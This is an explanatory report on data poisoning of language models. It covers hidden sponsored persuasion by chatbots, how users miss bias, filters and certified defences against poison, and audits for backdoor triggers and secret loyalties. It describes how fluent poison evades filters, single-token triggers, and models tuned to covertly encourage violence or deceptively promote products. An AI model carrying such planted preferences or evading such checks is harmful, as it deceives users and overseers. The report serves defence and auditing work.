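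Salvi and colleagues also compared how the persuasive chatbots described sponsored and other books. The chatbots heavily praised nearly every sponsored book but seldom made up facts. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used in each conversation. Still, this way of describing the alternatives resembles the kettle answer that mentioned only Belvane's faults. A shopper would have to notice what was missing from the description of a book they didn't choose to detect the bias.

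The "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and detection accuracy reached only 35.1% even with the label on screen. The scoring may explain part of that low figure, since someone who saw the label but didn't consider open advertising a bias would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

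When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, about a third of each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

People are easily steered towards a cheap e-book because there is no wrong choice and little to lose. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a car would probably read more than one source, so these figures are likely too high for expensive purchases.

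### Advertisements that look like help

An earlier study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also found that labels often fail to make users notice advertising. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot that had no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones, which took the form of product recommendations worked into its answers. About half (49%) of those given the labelled version noticed no advertisements, and very few clicked on the label to learn more.

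Many participants noticed that the chatbot mentioned particular products, but they didn't necessarily think of this as advertising. They rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than answers with none. A specific product name may make advice feel more useful. Once they knew about the advertisements, participants called the practice manipulative.

Several people tried to find out about the advertising by asking the chatbot. That might work if the advertising comes from a written instruction the model can read. A model with a planted preference has no such instruction, and models are poor at reporting their own biases.

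### Accurate history that shifts opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a slant that came from training and that nobody had asked for. A planted preference also comes from training, so their experiment is a closer match for it.

Researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

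Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual opinions vary.

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
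|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

An effect size of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the default summary, which the model wrote without being told to take a side, moved opinion about half as far as the one written to be liberal.

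The default effect was statistically significant in the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Both events were protest movements, so the result may not apply to other kinds of history. Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral standard, so the experiment shows that the two accounts led to different opinions, but not which of them was slanted. The experiment also measured opinions, which can shift whether or not a reader notices the framing.

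*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' opinions moved towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most participants didn't notice the influence and described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

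*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) also found that people writing with an AI assistant didn't notice its influence. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. A chatbot user may feel safe for the same reason, being free to ignore a recommendation.

### Why people expect machines to be impartial

People usually discount advice from someone who stands to gain from it. A salesperson who praises Tarrow kettles may earn a commission, but a computer program that praises them seems to have nothing to gain.

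According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people in four experiments by Tormala and Lu were more open to a political message opposing their own views when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had. They were also more willing to share such arguments and less hostile to the other side. This effect could help calm political arguments, but it would also help a planted claim gain acceptance.

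Interviews also suggest that users trust chatbots. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews in October 2025 with 53 habitual chatbot users in the United States and India. One of its main findings was that few users knew much about how journalism or chatbots work, but they generally trusted chatbots. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative American group that accuses chatbots of political bias, quotes this finding. In 20 separate interviews reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, every participant preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI as less biased.

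Users who trust a chatbot may still check its answers. CNTI's *Case Studies* describes a user who nicknamed ChatGPT "Curler", told it to be "blunt" and "unbiased", and still compared its answers with traditional news sources. Checking can catch a false claim about a well-reported war, but it works less well on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, where a planted claim is most likely to succeed.

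People who have already chosen to use chatbots are a poor guide to the general public. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or they may come to trust them through use. Either way, the people who read the most chatbot answers are less suspicious of them than average.

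In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants who trusted AI less rated an automated fact-checker as more biased. Their ratings partly reflected what they already thought of AI, so feeling that a system is biased isn't good evidence that it is.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), an essay that reviews earlier research, describes advice from software as a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't observe directly. People therefore judge it by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone. In one experiment the essay cites, readers compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 personal problems with those of newspaper advice columnists and rated ChatGPT's as more balanced. Readers who judge by tone can miss the same planted preferences as automatic detectors that look for offensive language.

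An answer can also seem impartial because it agrees with the reader. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to a model about a personal conflict, and the model had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. The Transmitter reports that people often describe such flattering models as "objective" or "fair". If the same happens with products, people who already like Tarrow kettles would be the least likely to suspect that the model had a planted preference for them.

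### When people do see a slant

People can also be good at noticing bias, at least in politics. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers on 30 political topics (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

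These participants had advantages that an ordinary user lacks, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the experiment with books, where most people noticed nothing. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they compared anonymous answers side by side, and the researchers had asked them to look for a slant. A chatbot user normally sees one answer and is thinking about something else.

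The topics were also familiar, which makes omissions easier to notice. One model answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Anyone who has followed that debate knows those arguments. But if a model recommends one of two novels a reader doesn't know, the reader can't tell what it left out about the other.

The same research shows that perceived slant depends on wording. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex" and gave arguments from both sides. Participants then saw less bias and trusted the answers more. The instruction changed the models' answers without any retraining. Users might also see less bias in a poisoned model's answers, and trust them more, if the answers acknowledged both sides before gently favoring one.

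Even people who see a slant can't tell whether anyone planted it, since ordinary training data also leans politically.

### What warnings and labels do

If people miss bias because they aren't looking for it, a warning should help. Warnings have helped in some experiments and failed in others.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. When participants received no warning, their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

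One warning told participants that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, much as a developer might say after finding a slanted corpus. This warning reduced the average change to 0.93 points, 23% less than without a warning. A stronger version added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party, and reduced the change to 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning. People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

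In DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, a vaguer warning had an effect indistinguishable from zero. Participants were told that AI systems may have some bias despite their designers' efforts, and that they should treat AI as a helpful tool rather than a final authority.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much better result from a general warning. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against most participants' views on housing or other political subjects. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to manipulate people, and that they may emphasise one side. Opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning, and warnings cut that movement by 48%. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would argue for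 made no detectable difference.

The wording may explain why one general warning worked and the other failed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described a remaining flaw that companies were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's described a possible motive. People seem to resist more when they think someone is trying to influence them. But the experiments also differed in their subjects and in the chatbots' instructions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

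Other warnings and labels had weaker effects. Warning people about the biased writing assistants didn't stop their opinions from shifting. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the writer didn't change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels. Knowing that a machine wrote something evidently doesn't make people think it is biased.

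Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on a task with right and wrong answers. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease, first with advice from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, and then alone. Participants who had read a warning about errors and bias were less likely to repeat the AI's biased mistakes when working alone. But in the last experiment, even the warned participants made more errors than people who had worked without the AI from the start.

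Warnings may work best when a chatbot argues openly, because people can answer an open argument more easily than a half-finished sentence or a flat description of a rival product. If so, warnings would help least against the bias that is hardest to see.

Warnings can also do harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people more likely to hold on to mistaken beliefs, because they led people to distrust a chatbot that was giving accurate information. A developer who doesn't know that a model is poisoned also can't warn users about a particular preference, and can only give a general warning that applies equally to the model's good answers.

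### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Users can miss a bias without being persuaded by it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

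After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that was about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the yes-or-no question.

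The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

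More exposure didn't obviously make the chatbot more persuasive. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would give it the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys didn't show a growing effect either. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell, the senior researcher on the history experiment, suggested that small effects could build up in frequent users. These results count against that suggestion, but the two experiments are hard to compare because one used brief asides and the other whole summaries.

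Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it slightly more biased, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, as if one person in eight had raised their rating by one point. They were also a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so ordinary users may notice less.

The open argument was far easier to notice than the hidden ones. People rated the chatbot that made it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that chatted about autumn, but it changed opinions about ten times as much as the hidden arguments did. Similarly, when the books were labeled "Sponsored", more people detected the promotion, but most still chose a sponsored book. People can therefore be persuaded by a bias they have noticed, and going almost unnoticed does not guarantee that a bias will persuade many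 people.

These experiments differ in ways that matter for judging what a planted preference could do. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to fit its argument into conversations about other things, and it was trying to reverse a view its users already held. Salvi and colleagues' participants had asked for a recommendation, had no favourite among the books, and chose on the spot. A planted preference for a kettle brand would reach people in much the same position, since it appears when somebody asks about kettles. A preference about basic income would mainly reach the few users who raise the subject, many of whom have already made up their minds.

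## Finding and removing poison before training

Users often miss a chatbot's bias, so preventing planted bias is mostly up to developers. It is cheapest to remove poison before training, because a developer who finds it later may have to retrain the model. Ordinary pipeline filters are little help. In tests by Graf and colleagues, they let poisoned pages through almost as often as clean ones.

Researchers have built other filters specifically to find poison. They tested most of them on images or small classifiers, so the percentages don't apply directly to language models, but the reasons for failure often do.

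### Outlier removal

An outlier filter discards examples that look unlike the rest of the data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* the reasoning that poison resembling clean data would hardly change the model, so effective poison ought to look different. A simple version finds the average of the examples in a category and discards the 5% farthest from it.

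Such filters stop crude poison. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the five filters in their study. They then designed attacks to evade the filters and found that poison doesn't have to look unusual. For example, a filter that removes isolated examples will accept poisoned ones that lie close together. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised an email spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attackers in these tests knew the clean training data and the test questions, which a real attacker might not know.

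An image experiment in *Witches' Brew* (2020) gave a similar result. An outlier filter discarded 500 images, and on average 248 of them were poisoned. Discarding 500 at random would have removed 200 poisoned ones.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose a newer method in *TraceGuard*. They argue that a few examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so poisoned examples tend to repeat an association. Their filter ranks pairs of images and captions by several signs of this repetition, such as a phrase that recurs beside otherwise unrelated images, and removes pairs that rank high on more than one sign. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed examples from datasets that contained no poison.

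TraceGuard compares images with text, so it can't be used directly on a text corpus. If 250 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix were poisoned, a text filter with the same error rates would remove 246 of them, along with about 170 million clean documents. Developers already discard far more than that, so they might accept the loss. But they couldn't find out who planted the poison by reading the rejected documents, because only about one in 690,000 would be poisoned.

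Planted opinions are hard to detect with any of these methods. The web contains millions of honest paragraphs praising products, so one more is not an outlier. Repetition isn't a reliable sign either, because satisfied owners of the same product also repeat each other.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter drops text that a language model finds improbable, so it works on strange poison such as gibberish. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 14, or an average loss of about 2.6 per token. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have an average loss of at least 11.5. A document that is half ordinary text and half random tokens then has an average loss of about 7.1, or a perplexity of about 1,200. A filter should easily catch documents like those Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor.

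Fluent poison can pass a filter that removes unpredictable text. In the experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, the poisoned promotions were more predictable than the clean training examples, so a stricter threshold would have removed clean text first. Strict thresholds may also remove legitimate but unusual writing, such as poems, dialect or text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data.

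Filtering also depends on which model scores the text. A similar filter, one of those that Koh and colleagues defeated, trains a model on all the data, poison included, and discards the examples that this model fits badly. But a model that has learned from the poison may fit it well. A developer can avoid this by scoring the text with a model trained on other data, as long as that data doesn't contain the same poison.

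### Comparison with a trusted set

Some defences start from a small set of examples that the developer believes to be clean, and use it as a reference for everything else. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) warns that these defences can fail even when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. The evidence comes from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which tested five of them on images. Three of the five examine or repair a trained model rather than filter data, but they also depend on a trusted set.

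| What the defence does | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean trusted set | Result with the poisoned set | Result of guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.1% found | 50% found |
| Removes a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Recognises a model with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score of 99.9 | 62.8 | 50 |
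| Removes a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| Trains a model despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% | 70.0% |

The defences in the table varied more than the warning implies. Only I-BAU failed with less than 1% poison. Two others failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. The last defence was still useful when a fifth of its trusted set was wrong. But one bad image in 100 made the first defence far worse than guessing.

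Checking the trusted set by hand may not be enough. In the same research, Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and only slight changes to the picture. They did much better when the poisoner had also changed the label. Someone reviewing text would probably also spot gibberish at once but miss one paid review among a hundred sincere ones.

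Zeng and colleagues therefore automated the choice of the trusted set. Their method searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, which tends to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. It selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. However, it relies on poisoned examples differing statistically from clean ones, and examples that plant an opinion may not differ in this way.

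SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses a few confirmed examples of poison as well as clean ones. In the standard test, a person has verified 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. The program gives every other image a score:

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ is larger the more closely image j resembles the one being scored. The score is therefore a weighted vote, and the program removes any image that scores 0.5 or above. Against attacks that used no trigger, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test on one standard dataset, while discarding no more than about 2% of the data. On a harder dataset, it found only half of the poison. Some backdoors also survived filtering and still worked on 13% to 46% of test images.

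Nobody has shown that a trusted set would work for opinions in a web corpus, and choosing the documents would be difficult. A random sample of 1,000 documents would probably contain no poison, but it would also contain nothing about an obscure product, so it wouldn't show what honest text about that product looks like. The developer would have to collect pages about the product. In the earlier example, someone added 250 favourable pages to the 400 that already existed. If the developer picked 20 of those 650 pages at random as the trusted set, about eight would be poisoned.

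### Judging by another model

A developer can also have a language model read each document and flag suspicious ones. Unlike a perplexity filter, the model can judge a text by its meaning. It could well reject the planted comment that gravity does not exist in Australia, even though a quality classifier scored that comment highly.

However, a judge that trained on the same web pages may have learned the planted preference, so it may not recognize it as a bias. The general-purpose model that Chaudhari and colleagues used as a judge missed their planted promotions, and a developer rarely knows which bias to tell a judge to look for.

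Even a perfect reader couldn't tell some poison from honest text. "Tarrow kettles are reliable" is the same sentence whether an owner or a marketing agency wrote it. A judge that flags praise will flag both, and removing both can bias the data in the other direction. Of the 650 pages in the earlier example, 410 are favourable and 240 are not. If the judge removes 80% of the favourable pages, honest and planted alike, 82 remain. The favourable share is then 82 of 322, or 25%, compared with 40% before anyone added poison.

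*Phantom Transfer* reported in February 2026 that a planted preference had survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

### Guarantees for filtered data

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so some researchers have looked for guarantees, meaning mathematical limits on the damage any attack of a given size can do.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for simple classifiers trained after outlier removal. Suppose the attacker adds ε poisoned examples for every clean one. For any setting θ of the classifier's parameters, the limit is

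U(θ) = L(θ) + ε × M(θ)

where L(θ) is the average loss on the clean data and M(θ) is the highest loss that any example accepted by the filter could have. If the average clean loss is 0.10, the worst acceptable example has a loss of 3 and the attacker adds 3% poison, the limit is 0.10 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.19.

The limit holds because training minimizes total loss. Whatever poison the attacker chooses, θ is always an available choice of parameters, so the total loss after training is no higher than U(θ). The loss on clean data is part of that total, and no example has a negative loss, so the clean loss can't exceed U(θ) either. The researchers then search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. A good filter helps by making M(θ) smaller.

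This guarantee is approximate. It assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter removes little clean data that matters.

The results depended heavily on the data. On two sets of images, the researchers tested an idealised filter that knew the true average of each category. Even with 30% poison, the upper limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, their attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. Text is easier to poison because a review can use thousands of different words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

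A real filter must also estimate what is normal from data that may be poisoned. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on handwritten digits, the guarantee still held with up to 5% poison. At 30%, the poison shifted the filter's averages, and the error rate reached 40%.

The same three researchers followed this work with the stronger attacks of 2018, which defeated a wider range of filters. The earlier guarantees applied only to particular filters and datasets, so the later attacks don't disprove them. But these attacks show that a filter's success against existing attacks is weak evidence of its safety.

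These guarantees may also fail to protect against planted preferences, because they limit only a classifier's average error over all its test questions. If few of those questions were about kettles, a model could answer every kettle question wrongly and still stay within the limit.

### Guarantees by voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) found a way to guarantee individual answers against poison without identifying it. They divide the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and decide the answer by a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's contents, so adding a poisoned document changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

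Suppose there are 1,000 models. On some question, 600 vote for answer A, 300 vote for B, and the other 100 are split among other answers. Each poisoned document could at worst turn one A vote into a B vote, which reduces A's lead by two. After 150 such changes the vote is 450 to 450. The general formula is

r = (a − b) / 2, rounded down

where a is the number of votes for the winner, b is the number for the runner-up, and r is the number of added documents that cannot change the result. Here r = (600 − 300)/2 = 150. If the rule for breaking ties favours B, the formula counts one extra vote for B, and r falls to 149.

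The result doesn't depend on the documents' content. The method counts fluent, truthful-sounding text the same as gibberish, so it avoids the weakness the filters share.

However, each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in two image tests. The last column gives the number of images that could be added or removed while the system still guaranteed correct answers for half of the test images.

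| Task | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

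Voting worked well on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. Photographs are harder to learn, and with 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong more often than it was right, and no guarantee could cover even half of the images.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used smaller models for smaller parts of the dataset. Training 16 models this way took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single model. But accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, and classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task well to get the number of parts.

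Large language models don't satisfy that rule, because they need nearly all the text their developers can find. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If they had split that corpus into 1,000 equal parts, each part would have held 260 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model with 13 million parameters, a fifth the size of the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained. Training 1,000 full-size models instead would take 260 trillion tokens and 1,000 times the computing power, and the developers would have to run all 1,000 to produce each answer.

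Voting also works poorly for written answers. A classifier outputs one of a few labels, but a chatbot generates hundreds of tokens per answer, each chosen from many thousands. Changing one token can alter everything after it, so a guarantee for the whole answer would need a safe margin of votes at every step.

The method would probably stop the backdoor that needed 250 documents. Spread at random over 1,000 parts, those documents would reach about 220 models, and most of these would get only one, too few to learn the trigger. An obscure product would be harder to protect. If the corpus contained 400 honest pages about it, about two thirds of the models would have none of them. Their votes would be little better than guesses, so the winning answer might not have a large enough lead to be safe from poisoning.

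A much better guarantee than partition voting's may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples to learn.

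### Filtering by source

If nothing in a paid review distinguishes it from a sincere one, a developer can still try to find out where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest several measures based on this idea but haven't tested them.

Their most direct suggestion is to separate readers' comments from the article above them, then either delete the comments or filter them more strictly. Only 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comment sections, so deleting comments would remove little text overall. But it would remove useful discussions as well as spam, and it wouldn't affect sponsored articles or a poisoner's own websites.

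A milder measure would keep pages where anyone can post without an account but give them less weight in training. These are about 0.8% of all pages, according to the study.

Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. A sudden burst of similar comments on old articles would stand out. But honest discussions also grow over time, and the comparison would miss poison posted before the first crawl. It also conflicts with ordinary duplicate removal, which discards the older copies needed for comparison.

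Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post and moderate repetitive comments, which could stop some poison before a crawler collects it. Most pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could prevent strangers from posting on many pages.

Developers often filter out propaganda with lists of banned sites. A list takes little work to apply and its effect is easy to explain, but it misses text that has spread to sites not on the list. Most of the Chinese state wording in the study by Waight and colleagues had spread this way.

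### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

The developers of TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages, excluded a list of banned sites and then filtered the remaining Russian text by subject, as Bergmanis and colleagues explained in March 2026. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics according to which words tend to occur together. The developers then removed every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents.

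The method assumes that a document's subject is a good guide to its slant. This makes it effective against fluent propaganda, because it doesn't have to recognise the text as propaganda. But it would probably remove a Russian journalist's report against the war along with an article supporting it.

One objection is that such a filter itself reflects a viewpoint. The developers decided which subjects were too contaminated to keep, and applied this rule to Russian but not to the other 33 languages. A government with different politics could use the same technique to remove criticism of itself and call the result a cleaner corpus.

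The developers say that blocking the sites banned under EU law was a legal obligation, not an editorial decision. They defend the subject filter by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a law of December 2022 effectively criminalises publicly expressing views on LGBT rights that differ from the state's. The developers argue that Russian web text on these subjects therefore reflects what people may legally publish, whereas writers in the model's other languages can disagree in public.

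This is a good reason to distrust the Russian text as a sample of opinion, and keeping that text would also have favoured a viewpoint. But this is a weaker reason to delete whole subjects, because the filter also removes the Russian writers who disagree with the state. The developers also cite NewsGuard's 2025 test of chatbots, which didn't measure the effect of training data.

Nobody knows how well the filter worked. The developers didn't train a second model without it, because that would have cost too much, and they ran no tests for political bias. They found no suitable tests for most of their languages, and they warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. They also say that heavy filtering of Russian text may have removed social and cultural detail, such as public discussion on forums. The model's Russian output about the war probably now depends more on what it learned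 from other languages.

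## Testing a trained model for hidden bias

TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian text but never tested whether the finished model was less biased as a result. An auditor does this kind of testing, and may be an employee of the developer, an outside evaluator or someone who has downloaded an open model. What an auditor can find depends largely on what they have access to.

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | Weakness against a planted preference |
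|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot | Asking questions | Somebody has to ask about the right subject |
| The model's parameters | Reading exact probabilities and internal activity | Nothing shows what the normal values would be |
| A clean earlier version | Measuring what later training changed | Doesn't help if the poison was in the web corpus |
| The training data | Searching for pages about a subject | A paid review can read like a sincere one |
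| A suspicion of the subject | Swapping names and comparing answers | Can't show where a preference came from |

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much a suspicion helps an auditor find a hidden loyalty. They tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a Chinese open model, to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views of that kind. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and otherwise behaved normally.

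The researchers then wrote test prompts for auditors with different amounts of knowledge. Prompts written without the politician's name never exposed the loyalty, even when they drew on the kind of conversation that triggered it. Prompts for auditors who knew the name but not the kind of conversation exposed it in at most 17% of answers, depending on the model and the technique.

A preference for a kettle brand should be easier to confirm than this, because the auditor only has to ask about kettles and doesn't need an extremist user. But the auditor still has to think of testing that topic.

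### Searching for a trigger

Anyone who downloads an open model has its parameters, but usually has neither its training data nor a version they know to be clean. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models to test what an auditor can do in that position. They tuned six open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on data that was 1% to 10% poison. The poison had one of four aims: to make the model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, turn strongly negative in tone, or write negatively about Elon Musk. The first three needed a trigger, often just the token "pls". The auditor knew the aim but not the trigger.

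Gradient-based search never recovered a trigger. This method starts with a short string of tokens, calculates which replacements would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, tries them, and repeats this up to 300 times. It found strings that made the models misbehave, but such strings also exist for clean models.

A cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method worked well where the trigger had a strong effect and the model rarely showed the behaviour without it. One version of Qwen3-4B showed the behaviour so readily that 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger.

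Because the list always contained the trigger, the experiment shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. For a single-token trigger the difference is small, since an auditor could try the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that takes 15 million short answers. A two-token trigger has 10 billion possible combinations and would take 1.5 trillion answers.

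Hughes and colleagues also used the parameters to tell real triggers from other provoking strings. They calculated how strongly the input and the parameters jointly affected the model's internal signal for refusing, first without a candidate string and then with it. Planted triggers tended to reduce this joint effect more than the other strings did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least a fifth removed most of the false candidates and nearly none of the real triggers.

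The attack on Musk is the one most like a preference bias. Any question that brings up Musk triggers it, whatever the wording, so there is no single token for an auditor to find. In the most successful version for each of the six models, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative. An auditor could test a list of names instead, but the list would have to include every person, brand and product that somebody might want to promote or attack. Clean models also give negative answers about many people, so such an answer stands out much less than a "safe" label on a question about poisoning.

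Ordinary tests showed one possible sign of poisoning. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some models with planted negative attitudes scored up to 10% higher than matching clean models. But the auditor in this scenario has no matching clean model, so they can't tell that the score is unusual.

### Having another model ask the questions

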